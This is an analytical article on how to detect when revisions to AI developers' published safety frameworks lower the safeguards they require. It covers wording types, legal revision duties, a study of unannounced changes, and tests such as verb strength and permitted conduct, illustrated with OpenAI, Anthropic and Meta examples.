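# Detecting reductions in required safeguards when AI safety framework language changes

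## What safety frameworks require and how their wording is revised

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and manage catastrophic risks from its models, such as expert help with a biological weapon or an automated cyberattack on a power grid. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. A main criticism was that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

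Developers also revise these documents often. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, lists frameworks from five developers, dated between April and September 2025. By then, Anthropic had reached version 2.2, OpenAI version 2, Google DeepMind version 3.0 and Meta version 1.1. Some revisions add safeguards, while others remove a named safeguard or replace it with looser language. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened over time without clear justification, and noted that without a change log an outsider cannot easily tell a weakening from a sensible adaptation. A screener, meaning a person or program that compares two versions and reports whether the developer reduced the required safeguards, has to make that distinction from the wording.

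### How a threshold triggers a safeguard

Most safeguards in a framework are conditional. The developer names a level of dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model reaches that level. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a threshold for measured risk with a threshold for how well the safeguards measurably work. When risk crosses its threshold, the safeguards must already have reached theirs. A developer that cannot meet this condition should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can.

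METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the standpoint of an imaginary developer. One of its thresholds covers hacking, and a model reaches it when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that prevents most malicious attackers from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Before releasing it to outsiders, the company must check the identity of any customer who wants to use its advanced hacking capabilities. METR includes these measures to show how a framework is structured and warns that they may not be enough for the risk.

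The protection against theft is a security safeguard, which keeps the weights from leaving the developer's control. The identity check is a deployment safeguard, which limits the harm a model can do, or that people can do with it, once people or other systems can use it. Neither replaces the other, because a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model on private machines without an identity check, and even perfect protection of the weights does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model.

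Because the commitment is conditional, a developer can change it by editing either the condition or the safeguards. If METR's imaginary company changed eight hours to forty and kept the wording of both safeguards, a model that could solve ten-hour challenges but not forty-hour ones would no longer require either safeguard.

### One safeguard in three wordings

A commitment is any single statement in a framework that binds the developer, strongly or weakly, to a practice. Suppose a company worries that an employee will steal its model weights. It could word the commitment in any of these ways.

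| Kind of wording | Invented text | The least the company could do and still comply |
|---|---|---|
| Specific requirement | "Two security officers must approve every copy of the model weights before anyone makes it." | Hold the approval step each time, however cursory the officers' review |
| Outcome-based requirement | "No employee acting alone can copy the model weights out of our systems." | Use any measures it likes, provided that no lone employee could succeed |
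| Reasonableness standard | "We take reasonable measures to protect the model weights from insiders." | Whatever it can defend as reasonable, perhaps no more than a log of who opened which file |

A specific requirement states which measure to take. An outcome-based requirement states the result and leaves the choice of measures open. A reasonableness standard states neither a measure nor a testable result, and words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" have the same effect as "reasonable". These differences affect how an auditor checks compliance. To check the two-officer rule, the auditor asks for the approval records. To check the outcome, the auditor might hire someone to attempt the theft from an ordinary employee's account. To check "reasonable measures", the auditor must first decide what is reasonable, and the company will have its own opinion about that.

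Real frameworks often use loose wording. Stelling and colleagues report that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development, and that companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. They acknowledge that this may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. This is a fair point, because a company that named a particular filter two years ago may have a better one now but still be bound to use the old one. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also uses loose wording. In the passages that the Future of Life Institute compares with company frameworks, the code requires "appropriate" safety mitigations and "adequate" cybersecurity protection, so a developer that moves to such wording may simply be copying the regulator.

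METR shortened the summary of its example framework between August and November 2025. The August summary listed training data filtering, staged access to the model and encryption of the weights among the safeguards, while the corresponding lines in November required "sufficient safety mitigations" and "robust security mitigations". Both versions also have full sections on safety and security mitigations, and the shorter summary does not show that anything was removed from those sections. A screener who read only the summaries could wrongly report that the framework had replaced named measures with a reasonableness standard.

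### Floors and reductions

The floor of a text is the weakest set of safeguards that would comply with it. The right-hand column of the table roughly describes three floors. A reduction is a change to the text that lowers its floor.

By that definition, a company that replaces the two-officer rule with "reasonable measures" has reduced a required safeguard, because it could now stop using two officers without breaking its published commitment. The change is a reduction even if the company only meant to tidy the prose and goes on using two officers for years.

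Replacing the two-officer rule with the outcome is harder to judge. Under the old rule, a lone employee can leave with the weights if two careless officers approve the request, which the outcome-based text forbids. But the outcome-based text covers only employees who act alone, so two who conspire can copy the weights without anyone's approval. The old rule would at least have required them to submit a request to the officers. Whether the required minimum fell depends on which failure matters more, and that can't be determined from the two sentences.

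### What the text requires and what the developer does

A floor describes what a developer may do, and the developer's actual practice can change in the opposite direction. A company might delete the two-officer rule in the same month that it installs hardware that prevents anyone from copying weights, which would make its practice stricter even though its framework requires less. Another might add a strict rule to its framework but never staff the team that is supposed to apply it.

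Both kinds of gap appear in disputes about real companies. OpenAI (2026) says its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Comparing framework versions could not confirm or refute this allegation, because it concerns conduct. Stelling and colleagues likewise note as a limitation of their scoring that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

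The screener still judges the text, partly because outsiders can read a framework but mostly cannot inspect a security team. The text also determines what the developer is accountable for. California law requires the largest developers to comply with their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. When such a developer lowers the minimum its framework requires, it can be fined for fewer things, even if nothing inside the company changes that day. The company can also easily withdraw safeguards that go beyond those requirements, because it never promised to keep them.

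### Legal duties when a developer revises its framework

Frameworks were voluntary for most of their history. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes most risk management initiatives as voluntary, but notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. California was the first US state to do so, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, publish and comply with a framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the modified version and a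 justification within 30 days.

SB 53 does not define "material modification". Its definitions use the phrase for changes to a model, in a rule for counting computing power. The Act also requires each framework to explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but it doesn't require the same for changes to the framework itself. So the developer makes the first judgement. If it considers the move from two officers to "reasonable measures" immaterial, it will see no need to justify it. The section on revisions also does not require the developer to keep the old version online or to publish a redline, a copy of the new text that marks every insertion and deletion. The developer may redact parts of published documents, most obviously those about security safeguards, to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, but it must describe the character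 of the redaction and the reason for it where it can.

The Act sets no minimum for the safeguards themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government to verify what they claim. It includes the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California still has to make. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for the state, rather than companies, to set baseline standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If these proposals became law, no developer's framework could require less than the state's baseline.

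New York's RAISE Act imposes much the same duty as California's law. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed amendments that align the two laws, effective 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same 30-day rule and the same undefined "material modification". Two differences matter to a screener. The bill requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer approaches each topic, whereas California's law requires one that "describes how". The added wording might make it harder to replace a named safeguard with "reasonable measures". The bill also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules, which could define "material".

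Illinois followed in the summer of 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state has the same 30-day and justification requirements and also requires independent audits, which no other state had done. The framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Union asks for a fuller explanation. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and an optional code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer that updates its framework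 to include a changelog describing how and why it did so, and to send the update to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The description of how the framework changed is useful to a screener because a developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing what changed. The public may see less than the AI Office does, since METR's example, which follows the code closely, commits its imaginary developer to publishing summaries of the framework. Developers also write their own changelogs and can leave changes out.

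A company may also keep more than one document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices line up with SB 53 and the EU code, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A company could remove a safeguard from one document but keep it in the other, so a screener must identify which document contains the commitment before comparing texts.

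These laws give screeners dated versions, stated reasons and, in Europe, changelogs to work from. But neither the California statute nor the New York bill contains a test for whether new wording requires less than the old. No test is needed when a developer deletes a safeguard without replacing it. Comparison is harder when the developer changes the kind of requirement as well as its content, as with the two-officer rule and the promise about lone employees. Can a screener compare such different safeguards fairly, crediting the developer for a better measure but not for vaguer wording?

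## Finding the safeguards that changed

Before judging whether a safeguard became weaker, a screener has to find it in both versions. After a rewrite, an old requirement and its replacement may be in different chapters and share hardly any words, and a requirement that the developer dropped leaves no trace in the new text. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes a procedure for this search and uses it to follow individual commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks. The screener obtains both texts, splits the older one into commitments, matches each to its counterpart in the newer text, and then scans the newer text for commitments that have no predecessor.

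### Obtaining both texts

Developers do not always keep old versions online. Zhu took 35 files from the developers' sites and 14 from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores dated copies of web pages. Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of one compliance document from the portal that hosts it. The document's changelog is still public, but outsiders cannot check it against the missing versions.

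A version number does not reliably identify a text either. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without assigning a new version number. Most of these replacements fixed small things, such as the spelling of a contributor's surname or garbled letters in a PDF, but Meta's changed what its framework required. The company published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and by 28 March it had put up a different text under the same number. Meta had deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the sentence on scope, so the framework no longer covered models that match the capabilities of the leading ones, only models that exceed them. A model that equalled its best competitor would no longer need any of the framework's safeguards. Meta also changed the trigger for its commitment not to release a model, from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario".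 Two screeners comparing version 1.1 with version 2 could therefore get different results, depending on which text of version 1.1 each had downloaded.

To tell such files apart, Zhu recorded a hash of each one, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anything in the file changes. The monitoring service ConductAtlas automates this check for several hundred policy documents, mostly terms of service and privacy policies. According to ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified*, the service fetches each document daily and compares the old and new texts when the hash differs. Anthropic's Claude models then help rate how much the change matters to users.

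ConductAtlas also tracks OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. It recorded at least eight changes to the document between July and September 2026, none of which concerned the framework's content. On 6 July, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that the title line had disappeared and the word "Loading…" had appeared. On 7 September, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that the framework "now directs readers to different safety and research documentation", when OpenAI had only changed the "Keep reading" links below the text. Three days later, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) recorded that the loading message had gone. After improving its text extraction in October, ConductAtlas found that some of its alerts compared two identical texts. Its *This record has been withdrawn* (2026) retracts the alert of 10 July for this reason, and ConductAtlas retracted another from 4 September.

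False alarms like these take a screener a few minutes each. A missed change would be more serious, and ConductAtlas is likely to miss one because the address in its records is for the short web page on which OpenAI announces its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The monitored text was eight or nine sentences long, including the links. The framework itself is a PDF of about twenty pages, with sections on safety mitigations and security. If OpenAI replaced the PDF and left the announcement alone, a monitor of the announcement would report nothing. The same daily check would have caught a replacement like Meta's if it had been run on the PDF.

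The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs Watchtower, a public log of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of apparent violations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* summarises several of the project's analyses, including one of Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its core commitment to pause development. People write these analyses and sometimes question the companies, so readers learn why a change matters, which page alerts rarely explain. But most of Gallagher's cases concern whether a company obeyed its framework, and a log of notable cases is not a complete list of changes. Zhu used trackers only to locate possible versions, then took evidence from the developers' own files and the archive.

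### Matching old commitments to new ones

The screener extracts the commitments from both texts. Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment if the developer is its subject and the verb expresses an undertaking of any strength, from "must" down to "may". A description of practice, such as "we encrypt the weights", also counts, because companies usually write their standing policies in the present tense. Definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests do not count.

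This rule is hard to apply to real safeguard lists. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an appendix of security controls, which begins with a promise to require "the following practices" for models with High capability, meaning models that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Most of the entries that follow are instructions without a subject ("Ensure", "Adopt"), and one has employees as its subject. These entries would fail Zhu's test on their own, so the screener has to read each one together with the opening promise. In one sentence of the list, access to models must be strictly limited and must have strong multi-factor authentication, but it only "may require additional approvals". It is safer to split this sentence into three commitments, because otherwise OpenAI could drop one part and a screener might still record the sentence as present.

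The screener then looks in the newer text for the passage that governs the same kind of practice and the same object, whatever its position or wording. In the Beta version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to keep security "appropriately tailored" to any model with a high or critical level of risk, to prevent theft of the model. Version 2 does not contain that phrase, so a screener who only searched for it would wrongly report that OpenAI had removed a security safeguard. Matching by subject, the screener finds the appendix of security controls, which shows that OpenAI still had a security commitment, though whether those controls demand more than the old promise is a separate question.

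In a harder case, Zhu first recorded a commitment as removed, then changed the record to weakened. The Beta version promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, and Version 2 has no such sentence. On a second look, Zhu found a counterpart under which OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model if OpenAI decides that the model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. Recording the commitment as removed would have implied that OpenAI no longer promised any outside evaluation.

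Zhu gives every commitment one of six outcomes. The table applies them to the invented two-officer rule for copying model weights.

| Outcome | What the newer version might contain |
|---|---|
| Retained | "Nobody may copy the weights until two security officers have approved the copy." |
| Strengthened | "Three security officers must approve every copy before anyone makes it." |
| Weakened | "Two security officers should normally approve copies of the weights." |
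| Removed | Nothing about approval of copies, there or in any related document |
| Relocated | Nothing in the framework itself, but the rule survives in a separate security document or among recommendations to the industry |
| Added | The two-officer rule, where the older version had nothing on the subject |

A commitment that moves to another document has not been removed, because the developer still publishes it. But it may bind the developer less there. For example, if an approval step becomes a recommendation to the whole industry, no developer is required to follow it. The screener has to read the other document before deciding whether the minimum required safeguards have changed.

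When a safeguard in the older text is not matched to its counterpart in the newer one, it is wrongly counted as both a removal and an addition. An incomplete older text can also produce false additions. The Korean company Naver's 2024 framework is public only as a summary page, so anything the summary left out looks new in the full 2026 version. Zhu warns that the count of additions for Naver is too high.

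### Lists of safeguards

Developers often write safeguards as lists, and they can remove items from a list without changing the sentence around it. Zhu uses the wording that introduces the list to judge whether a removal is material. Every item after "including" is part of the requirement, so removing one is a material change. The same applies when the list itself forms the requirement, as with a set of numbered practices. Items after "such as", "for example" or "e.g." only illustrate a rule that would stand without them, so removing one doesn't change the requirement.

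Zhu argues that every item listed after "including" is required, even though the list is incomplete. This responds to an objection a lawyer might raise, that no item on an incomplete list is essential.

OpenAI's security appendix calls for several layers of defence, "including" physical security, divided networks, isolated workloads, data encryption and other controls. Suppose the next version left out data encryption and no other passage required it. OpenAI could then leave a High-capability model's data unencrypted without breaking its framework, which it can't do under the current text. The required minimum would be lower, so Zhu's rule gives the right answer. If OpenAI had written "such as" instead of "including", it could already have complied by using other barriers, and the deletion would not have lowered the minimum.

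The rule gives a wrong answer elsewhere in the same document. In a table of possible safeguards against malicious users, OpenAI lists robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), "including through adversarial training, inference-time deliberation, and more". OpenAI presents the table as examples of what it could consider and warns readers not to treat it as a definitive list of what it will do. Deleting "adversarial training" therefore could not reduce the required safeguards, but under the rule it would count as a material change. A screener should check whether the text around a list binds the developer before looking at the word that introduces the list.

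Changes to numbers are also difficult to classify. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and version 3.0 replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". By the list rule, "2x" was only an illustration, but Zhu still recorded a weakening because the threshold had lost its quantitative anchor. That verdict is defensible because version 3.0 also dropped the baseline years, which were not an example. Even as an illustration, though, "2x" had some force, because with it in the text the company could hardly have argued that a doubling was not substantial.

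A developer can also weaken a list of safeguards by changing only the word that introduces it. If OpenAI replaced "including" with "such as" before its list of security layers, an item-by-item comparison would show nothing missing, but OpenAI would no longer have to provide any particular item. In Meta's replaced file, an "i.e." in a definition became "e.g.", which turned an exhaustive list into a set of examples. Zhu did not consider this change material, but it would be material in a list of required safeguards.

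### Additions and the developer's own account

Once the screener has matched everything in the older text, whatever remains in the newer one is an addition. Zhu counted 173 additions, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision. A new commitment usually increases what the developer must do, but an addition can also be an exemption, which reduces those requirements and can be easy to overlook.

Footnote 6 in version 2 of OpenAI's framework exempts some models that OpenAI derives from another model by distilling it (training a new model on its outputs), fine-tuning it (training it further) or quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely to save computing power). If the original model had not reached the High threshold, the derived model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. Zhu classifies this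 as a weakening. The exception limits the weakening, and the main text still covers distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. But a company often discovers a gain by testing for it, and the footnote makes it easier to skip the test.

OpenAI attached a change log of twelve items to the same version. They include new categories of risk, new kinds of report and a lower priority for safety drills. None of them is about the footnote, so someone who relied on the change log would not learn that the exemption exists.

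Zhu measured how often this happens. Twelve developers have published frameworks since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and seven of them have at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven, producing 710 rows that each track one commitment. Claude, a language model, did the first pass, and Zhu reviewed the uncertain or disputed rows. Each row contains the wording from both versions and, for a material change, either the matching passage from the developer's account or a note that there is none. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence.

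For eight of the twelve pairs, the developer had published a revision account, which is its own statement of what it had changed. Zhu gave each material change in those pairs one of three labels, based on what a reader would learn from the account alone.

- **Announced:** the reader would learn that this commitment, or a recognisable group containing it, had changed in this direction. Meta's 2026 change log has an entry stating that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
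- **Partially announced:** the reader would learn which commitment or group had changed, but not how. Microsoft doubled the interval between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve and described this as "adjusting the update cadence".
- **Silent:** the reader would not learn of the change at all, as with OpenAI's footnote.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. It comes in two forms, depending on how one treats partial announcements:

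strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate counts both kinds and is 252 ÷ 392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only silent changes and is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%. Both rates depend on how finely one divides the text. If a developer rewrites a passage of three commitments and mentions the rewrite once in vague terms, counting each commitment separately adds three silent or partially announced changes instead of one. When Zhu counted whole sections of the frameworks, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

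The rates for the kinds of commitment that matter most to a safeguard screener are these:

| Kind of commitment | Material changes with an account | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 29 | 55% | 24% |
| Mitigation and deployment measures | 34 | 71% | 29% |
| Action that a test result requires | 57 | 53% | 28% |
| All commitments | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The table includes the third row because many safeguards are conditional. Zhu's mitigation category excludes measures that a framework requires only after a certain test result, so a screener who checked only the security and mitigation rows would miss promises such as withholding a dangerous model from release. The table is weak evidence that developers announce security changes more fully than mitigation changes, because there are few cases and the 95% intervals for the strict rates overlap widely (38% to 72% for security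 and 54% to 83% for mitigation). The table omits another 35 mitigation changes, about half of all those Zhu found, because they occurred in revisions by xAI, which published no account of any revision.

Developers were less open about weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187, including removals and relocations), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight pairs, though several of those seven had only two to four strengthenings. Zhu's significance test for the overall gap gives p = 0.022, but it assumes that the changes are independent, and changes that share a revision and changelog are not.

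On the lenient reading the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. The two readings differ in how they treat partial announcements, which account for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Developers therefore omitted weakenings only slightly more often than strengthenings, but they more often mentioned the topic of a weakening without giving its direction, as Microsoft did with its "cadence". Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since changelog writers may simply be keener to describe what is new. Vague entries like these can help a screener find passages that need a close reading.

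Longer accounts did not help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy ran to more than 14,000 words, yet it did not mention 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict reading, or 27 on the lenient one. Those 27 included the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline. The rate of unmentioned changes was somewhat lower where developers published more separate items, but with only eight pairs this is weak evidence. There is no sign so far that California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before that date and 67% for the five completed afterwards. The law requires a justification but does not require a list of changes.

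### What a redline adds

A redline avoids these omissions because it marks every edit. Only Anthropic publishes redlines. By July 2026 it had published them for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls "a comprehensive rewrite".

Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. On its policy page, Anthropic described two "minor updates" and some smaller edits for style and clarity. The redline contains fifteen edits. Zhu judged six of them editorial and found that the other nine produced five material changes among 61 commitments. A reader who had only Anthropic's page and changelog would have missed one of the five, a change to the rule for when an internal model needs a risk report. The reader would have learned that another change concerned how Anthropic uses internal feedback on those reports, but not the direction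 of the change.

The redline marks all five changes, so Zhu gives redlined revisions a silent revision rate of zero, which Zhu acknowledges is partly circular. The rate is also generous, because a change in a changelog counts as announced only if its direction is stated, and Anthropic stated no direction anywhere for two of the five. By the changelog standard, those two would be partially announced, making the strict rate 40% and the lenient rate zero.

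A screener who has both texts can produce a redline with any comparison program, so a redline from the developer mainly saves time and helps readers who lack the old version. With either redline, the screener still has to match the old commitments to the new ones. When a developer moves a paragraph, a simple comparison marks a deletion in one place and an insertion in another, and a redline of the framework cannot show that a deleted commitment survives in a different document. After a complete rewrite, nearly every line would be marked.

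A redline also doesn't show whether an edit corrects the policy or weakens it. Anthropic and Zhu had the same redline of version 3.1 but described the changes differently. Anthropic wrote that neither of its two main edits significantly changed the substance of the policy, while Zhu classified four of the five material changes in that version as weakenings.

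## Judging whether a reworded requirement became weaker

After matching an old commitment to its new wording, a screener can judge whether it became weaker or stronger in two ways. The screener can compare the two texts on a fixed list of features, or apply a stricter test and look for something that the new text permits and the old one did not.

### Six dimensions of a commitment

The six dimensions by which Zhu decides whether a change is material can also show its direction. The safeguards in this table are invented.

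| Dimension | Earlier text | Weaker text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "We encrypt the weights of every model." | "We encrypt the weights of every released model." |
| Trigger | "We filter biology questions once a model matches a graduate student." | "We filter biology questions once a model matches a leading expert." |
| Actor | "An outside firm tests our filters before release." | "Our own staff test our filters before release." |
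| Obligation strength | "We will scan outgoing traffic for stolen weights." | "We aim to scan outgoing traffic for stolen weights." |
| Disclosure | "We publish the results of each security audit." | "We give our board the results of each security audit." |
| Consequence | "If a filter fails its test, we withdraw the model." | "If a filter fails its test, we review the model." |

Reversing the change in any row strengthens the requirement. Zhu decided against judging commitments by the strength of their verbs alone because most material changes affected something else, such as who had to act or what followed from a test result. In August 2025, for example, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them, and Zhu recorded a weakening because the actor had changed.

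A company can weaken a commitment without weakening a safeguard. In the disclosure row, the company still carries out the audit and the weights are as secure as before, but the public learns less. A screener looking for weaker safeguards should record such changes separately.

### The ladder of verbs

To judge obligation strength, Zhu ranks verbs on four rungs, from strongest to weakest:

1. must, will, commit to, or a plain present tense ("we encrypt")
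2. intend to, aim to, expect to
3. may, could, consider
4. recommend, encourage

The ladder draws on legal drafting. Zhu follows *Reading Law* (2012), a handbook by the judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. It distinguishes mandatory words like "must", which impose a duty, from permissive words like "may", which leave a choice.

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines a similar scale of requirement words for internet standards documents. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows exceptions, but only for a good reason and after weighing the consequences. MAY makes a feature optional. Authors who use these words this way say so near the beginning of their document.

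A safety framework may not define the words that show how binding its requirements are. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026 as version 2 of the company's framework, has a three-page glossary that defines "deployment" and "threat modeling" but not "will", "should" or "may". Meta writes that mitigations "should be sufficiently robust" against realistic attacks, but "should" is awkward for a screener to classify because Zhu's ladder does not include it. Under Bradner's definitions, it falls between "must" and "may", so a change from "will" to "should" weakens a requirement.

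A screener also has to check what the verb applies to. "We will consider encrypting the weights" uses "will", a verb from the top rung, but only requires the developer to consider encryption. The word "may" is part of a firm limit in "No more than 20 employees may have access to the weights". The present tense is also open to dispute. Zhu puts "we encrypt the weights" on the top rung, but a developer could argue that it was describing its practice that year, not promising to continue it.

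### The permitted-conduct test

Under the stricter method, a new version of a framework reduces the required safeguards if it allows any conduct bearing on safeguards that the old version did not allow. A cut in disclosure is therefore not a reduction by itself.

Suppose the old rule is "No more than 20 employees may have access to the model weights." A revision can affect what the rule permits in four ways.

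| Case | New rule | Effect on what the company may do | Reduction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | "We give at most 20 employees access to the model weights." | None | No |
| Narrower | "No more than 10 employees may have access to the model weights." | It may no longer give access to 11 to 20 employees | No |
| Wider | "No more than 50 employees may have access to the model weights." | It may now give access to 21 to 50 employees | Yes |
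| Crossing | "No more than 50 employees may have access to the model weights, and each must log in with a hardware key." | It may now give access to 21 to 50 employees with keys, but may no longer let anyone log in without one | Yes |

In set notation, a revision passes if C(new) ⊆ C(old), which is true only of the equal and narrower cases.

A screener needs only one example that meets the new requirement but not the old one to report a reduction, such as a company that gives 30 employees access and issues each of them a key. Anyone who doubts the verdict can check that example against both texts. Clearing a change is harder, because the screener must be satisfied that no such example exists.

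The example must also comply with the rest of the new framework, since C(v) covers the whole version. Suppose the company raised its limit to 50 but added a rule elsewhere that only the twelve members of its security team may log in to the servers that hold the weights. Giving 30 employees access would still break the framework, so the higher limit would not have reduced the required safeguards.

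The test works even when it is unclear which of two safeguards is better. For example, replacing the two-officer rule with a promise about lone employees is a crossing change, because two conspirators could now copy the weights without asking anyone. This is a reduction under the test whether or not conspiracy is the more serious danger. The test is much less useful when nobody can say what C(v) contains, as when a framework requires "reasonable measures".

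### Triggers and guarantees

When a safeguard depends on a threshold, a developer can comply by applying the safeguard or by having no model that reaches the threshold. C(v) can therefore grow if the trigger narrows, so that fewer models need the safeguard, or if the safeguard itself weakens.

Programmers face a similar problem when they replace one part of a program with another, because other code may rely on the original. Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), argued that any property a programmer can prove about the original type of object should also hold for its replacement. So no operation in the replacement may require more before it runs than the original did (strengthening the precondition) or guarantee less about its result (weakening the postcondition).

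*Correct use of inheritance* (2011) illustrates the rule about promises with an operation that fetches an item from a set. A programmer writes code that relies on getting a real item. If someone later supplies a type of set that can return an empty value, the code can crash, even though the programmer followed the specification and may never have heard of the new type.

In a framework, the trigger corresponds to the precondition and the safeguard to the promise. A trigger may not narrow and a guarantee may not weaken. Let T be the set of models that trigger a safeguard and S the set of practices that would satisfy it:

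if T(old) ⊆ T(new) and S(new) ⊆ S(old), then C(new) ⊆ C(old)

A change that meets both conditions is not a reduction. If either condition fails, the screener looks for an example of newly permitted conduct. Like the programmer, a regulator or customer who relied on the old framework can safely go on relying on it only if every promise they could derive from the old text still holds. The parallel is imperfect because programmers can often state their conditions exactly enough for software to check, while a framework's triggers and guarantees are prose.

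### Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework (2025) rated a model High if it gave significant help towards a threat scenario, such as a small group making a known chemical weapon, but did not enable the whole scenario. The table of thresholds labelled this level "Do not release", and Meta wrote in the text that it would not release such a model externally.

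Version 2 labels the High level "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may deploy a High model if it has defined, implemented and validated mitigations that reduce the risk to that of a moderate or lower model. For chemical and biological risks, Meta also needs "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations withstand attacks.

The verb ladder shows no change because both versions use "will not", although version 2 adds an "unless". The consequence of a High rating did change, from blocking an external release to setting conditions for one. The permitted-conduct test also shows a reduction. Suppose Meta trains a model that would significantly help a small group make a chemical weapon, adds filters, validates them and releases the model to the public. Version 2 allows this release, which version 1.1, read literally, prohibited.

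Meta could argue, with some support from the text, that version 1.1 already allowed it to release a High model after reducing the risk. The listed measure for High models was to "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels", and the label for moderate models was "Release". Meta also wrote of restricting release "until risks can be mitigated". On this reading, a High model that Meta had made safe enough became a moderate one, and version 2 only makes the old rule explicit and requires better proof. But Meta wrote in its change log that all thresholds "now permit proceeding with sufficient mitigations", which would be an odd way to describe a permission that already existed.

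The gap between the two rules depends partly on what Meta accepts as sufficient. In an example Meta gives, a model asked questions that could help someone develop a biological weapon must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. This is only one criterion among several, but a model could meet it while giving unsafe answers to a fifth of the questions. Under a ban on release, the public could not have asked that model any questions.

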